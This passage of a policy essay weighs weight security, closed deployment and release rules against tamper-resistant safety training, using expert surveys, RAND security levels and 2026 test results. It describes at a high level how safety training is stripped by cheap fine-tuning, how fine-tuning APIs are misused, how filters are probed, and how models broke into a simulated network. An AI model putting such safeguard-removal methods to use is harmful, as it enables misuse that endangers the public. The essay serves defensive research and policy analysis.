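In *Expert Survey*, Joe O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025, each rating only areas they knew. (Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering study, is a different researcher.)

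Survey respondents rated each area's importance and tractability on a scale from 1 to 5. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The "promise" score is the product of the two average ratings. The last column gives each area's rank among the 76 that received enough ratings.

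| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing and isolated environments | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | 23 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 31 |
| Data auditing and filtering, and human feedback in pretraining | 4.00 | 3.50 | 14.00 | 38 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 |
| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 3.60 | 2.80 | 10.08 | 62 |
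| Targeted changes to model behaviour, including unlearning | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 67 |

Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect weights and data while a model is running. The survey's area on limiting harmful abilities is the closest match to tamper-resistant training. Its example research includes the 2022 method that TAR built on, although the raters didn't see the examples. The survey's "tamper-proofing" area concerns physical hardware.

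On these scores, weight security does better than the areas closest to TAR and unlearning, even on tractability, but it has almost no lead over data filtering. Only four people rated the importance of weight security, and if one of them had given it a point less, its promise score would have dropped to 13.8, below filtering's 14.0. The raters also disagreed unusually strongly about limiting harmful abilities. The experts gave their ratings before *Deep Ignorance* appeared and before the large retests of 2026.

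The survey classes weight security and several related areas as critical but hard to advance with $10 million in two years, and recommends larger programmes for them lasting two to five years. For smaller grants, it favours work such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, which scored well above both weight security and tamper resistance. A donor with $1 million who has given up on tamper resistance might therefore do better to fund something other than weight security.

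Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked projects within security. In this study, led by the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND, 14 workshop participants rated how important the projects were and seven other experts rated how difficult they would be. The researchers then calculated

```
cost-effectiveness  =  average importance / [ average effort × (existing efforts + 1) ]
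```

The last term roughly adjusts for marginal returns. If nine groups already work on a problem, the formula gives a tenth group one-tenth of the credit. This assumes that every group contributes equally, and the count leaves out most secret or unpublished work.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing for weights and code | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Tamper-proof hardware for storing and using weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
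| Methods for auditing AI companies' security | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Technical standards for securing AI models | 32.50 | 0.54 |
| Background checks for staff in sensitive jobs | 24.20 | 0.48 |

The two hardware projects are among the ten most important but have nearly the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects whose scores the paper publishes. None of those 20 is a tamper-resistant training method, so the ranking can't show which field should get additional funding.

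The importance scores also depend heavily on top ratings. The researchers converted a rating of 4 out of 5 to 10 points and a rating of 5 to 100, so if three of ten experts gave a 5 and the rest gave a 4, the average would be 37 instead of 10. Irregular sells security testing and audits, and the paper discloses that it could benefit from some of the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for this kind of bias.

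Even within security, work on auditing methods is by this measure more than 50 times as cost-effective as work on hardware for protecting weights, though the two are about equally important. A funder who moved money from tamper resistance to security would still have to choose the project carefully, because the most direct ways of protecting weights are also among the most expensive.

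## How far weight security and closed deployment can replace tamper resistance

A closed model's safeguards have to survive tampering only if someone steals the weights or the developer lets customers retrain the model. Weight security can therefore replace tamper resistance as long as the weights are hard enough to steal and the developer doesn't release them.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight security use the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts. The report defines each level by the attackers a system should withstand, and each level adds to the measures of the one below. It also lists 38 ways of stealing weights, including exploiting software flaws, bribery and armed break-ins.

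| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them |
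| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving users |

AI 2027's *Security Forecast* describes the attackers at SL3 as a team of about ten professionals, at SL4 as about 100 people with up to $10 million, and at SL5 as about 1,000 people with up to $1 billion.

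The limit on outgoing data works because weights are much bigger than the answers a model gives:

```
time to copy the weights  =  size of the weights / permitted output rate
```

At 100 kilobytes a second, copying 2 terabytes would take about 230 days, while the same rate would allow roughly 25,000 tokens of ordinary text a second. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and almost no burden, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They disagreed even more about stopping the most capable attackers. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

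Each level also describes a single operation, so the risk grows when several operations target the same company, just as it grows when an attacker repeats a fine-tuning run with new random seeds. Unlike failed fine-tuning runs, though, failed break-ins can alert the company, which can then respond.

### Where the leading developers stand

Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few had perhaps begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. A year later, an online essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put leading companies at roughly SL3. Both estimates come from outsiders, and companies reveal little that would let anyone check them. The essay also describes an April 2026 breach in which unauthorised people used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. This is less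 serious than taking the model's weights, but SL3 should prevent this kind of breach.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it aims to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights, but that it can't promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In its scaling policy, Anthropic describes such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. The roadmap gives no RAND security level, but according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the scaling policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry.

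OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for models with "Critical" capabilities even during development, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds the details vague or missing.

SL5 is further off. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart co-leads a task force that aims to give American companies the option of SL5 within three years, by about mid-2028. Thiergart thought the work needed to happen faster, and listed as an open question whether a company could serve users at all at that level. The task force's other co-lead heads the Institute for Security and Technology, whose *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* confirms that current best practice falls short of SL5.

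Anthropic's experience suggests that mid-2028 is optimistic. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. *Previous goals*, its archive of earlier targets, shows that it also postponed a study of such networks from May to September to free people for more general hardening. By October it had a prototype, which it had used mainly to measure lost productivity. It had not focused on the matching physical security, though it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

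Even SL3 is a much higher barrier than any safeguard in the retests. A ten-person criminal team could afford the $200 or less of computing time needed to undo data filtering, but should usually fail to steal weights from a company that meets SL3.

### What AI-run hacking changes

This comparison assumes that skilled hacking stays expensive. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. Unlike earlier simulations, this one had no deliberate weak path for the model to find. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at $429, and the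 older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

Twelve successes out of twelve imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. But those conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. The result is also hard to convert into a RAND level, because a simulated network can't test defences against bribery or physical theft.

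Suppose a real company's defences cut the chance of success to 5% per attempt. At $168 each, $10,000 would buy 59 attempts, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 95%. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because a competent security team would investigate the first few and close the gaps they exposed. Someone attacking downloaded weights faces no such team. Monitoring and response therefore become more valuable as attempts get cheaper, and a company without them could lose most of the advantage of keeping its model closed.

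The most capable attackers still seem to be ahead of the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of its Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its Elite ones. The more immediate change is among less capable attackers. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. A system that would have stopped a ten-person team in 2024 may not stop the same team with a 2026 model, so a company has to keep improving its security just to stay at SL3.

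Automated testing also helps closed deployment. Anthropic built a system that searches for ways past its biological-weapons filters and compared it with human testers competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and it took a day or two instead of weeks or months. Anthropic can then repair the filters on its own servers.

Thiergart notes that thieves can remove a stolen model's safety training, so tamper resistance would in principle be a useful backup. Current safeguards would add little, because anyone able to defeat SL3 security can afford a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning. Companies also keep internal versions of their models without refusal training, for research and testing, and a thief would probably prefer one of those.

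### Models that anyone can already download

RAND says that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. How much closed deployment protects the public therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gaps are probably longer.

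Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 finding that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. On general ability, Epoch AI found that the gap had averaged four months since January. The AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its 2025 tests. Its estimate covered progress only up to February 2026, and it warned that open-weight models might not repeat the more recent jumps.

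OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If the gap stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model that is as good at hacking would appear in May or June 2027, before Anthropic's 1 July target for its security improvements. Anyone could strip the open-weight model's refusals and use it against companies that keep their weights closed, so weak safeguards on open-weight models also make weight security harder.

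Training techniques can leak as well as weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that these techniques, unlike weights, aren't stored in a single file, and that a short conversation can reveal some of them. A rival who learns them still needs the computing power to train a model, but doesn't have to steal one. Tamper resistance doesn't help here either, because the rival chooses the new model's safeguards.

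### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Even perfect security against theft would not stop someone from misusing a company's fine-tuning service by sending it harmful examples, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The provider can inspect the examples a customer submits for fine-tuning, but Davies and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking training examples and answers one at a time is a fundamentally limited defence. A provider therefore also needs to look for patterns across a customer's whole dataset and test the fine-tuned model before deploying it. It can restrict fine-tuning to customers whose identity it has verified, or stop offering it for its most dangerous models.

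Tamper-resistant training might work better in a closed fine-tuning service than in an open release, because the provider controls the learning rate, the warm-up and the number of steps. Several defences failed when the attacker changed those settings. TAR, for example, held up at the lowest learning rate that Rosati and colleagues tried. TAR damages a model too much to be practical, but a less damaging method that also held up only at low learning rates could be useful to a provider. It would still have to withstand whatever data the customer sends, including the kind of harmless data that defeated RepNoise.

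RAND also considers on-premises deployment, in which another organisation runs the model on its own machines. The safety of the weights then depends on that organisation's security, or on hardware that keeps them encrypted while in use.

### Whether release rules and social defences are enough

Someone who has given up on durable safeguards can accept all these gaps and still see no reason to work on better safety training. Governments could instead test models with the safeguards removed and restrict the release of dangerous ones, and society could prepare for the misuse of models that are already public.

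The case for social defences is strong because they work wherever the attacker's model came from. A company that has fixed its software is harder to attack, whether the model is open-weight, stolen or jailbroken. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that nobody can now confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Organisations therefore have to prepare for attacks that use these abilities.

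Defenders may have little time. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Biology may be harder still, since *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that detecting biological threats and deploying countermeasures take longer to scale up. A safeguard that held for a year would be useful even if it eventually failed. But present methods, including data filtering, barely delay an attacker who has suitable data.

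Release rules have a different weakness because they bind only the developers they cover. The best open-weight model is Chinese and, by Raschka's measure, about three months ahead of the best American one. An American rule that blocked the next Ergo would leave Kimi K3.1 Pro available to everyone.

Better safety training also depends on developers choosing to use it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. Making refusals more durable would not help a model that doesn't refuse. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot, by contrast, deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. Since K3.1 Pro differs from its predecessor mainly in its later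 training, the reduction presumably came at that stage, and the retests of unlearning suggest that fine-tuning could reverse much of it.

A government could tie release rules to tamper resistance by allowing the release of models above some danger limit only if their safeguards survived serious tampering. No published method has met that standard in independent tests, so for now such a rule would effectively ban releasing those models. Researchers and companies that want highly capable open-weight models to remain legal under such a rule would have a direct interest in better tamper resistance. Weight security would not help them, because the weights of these models are meant to be public.
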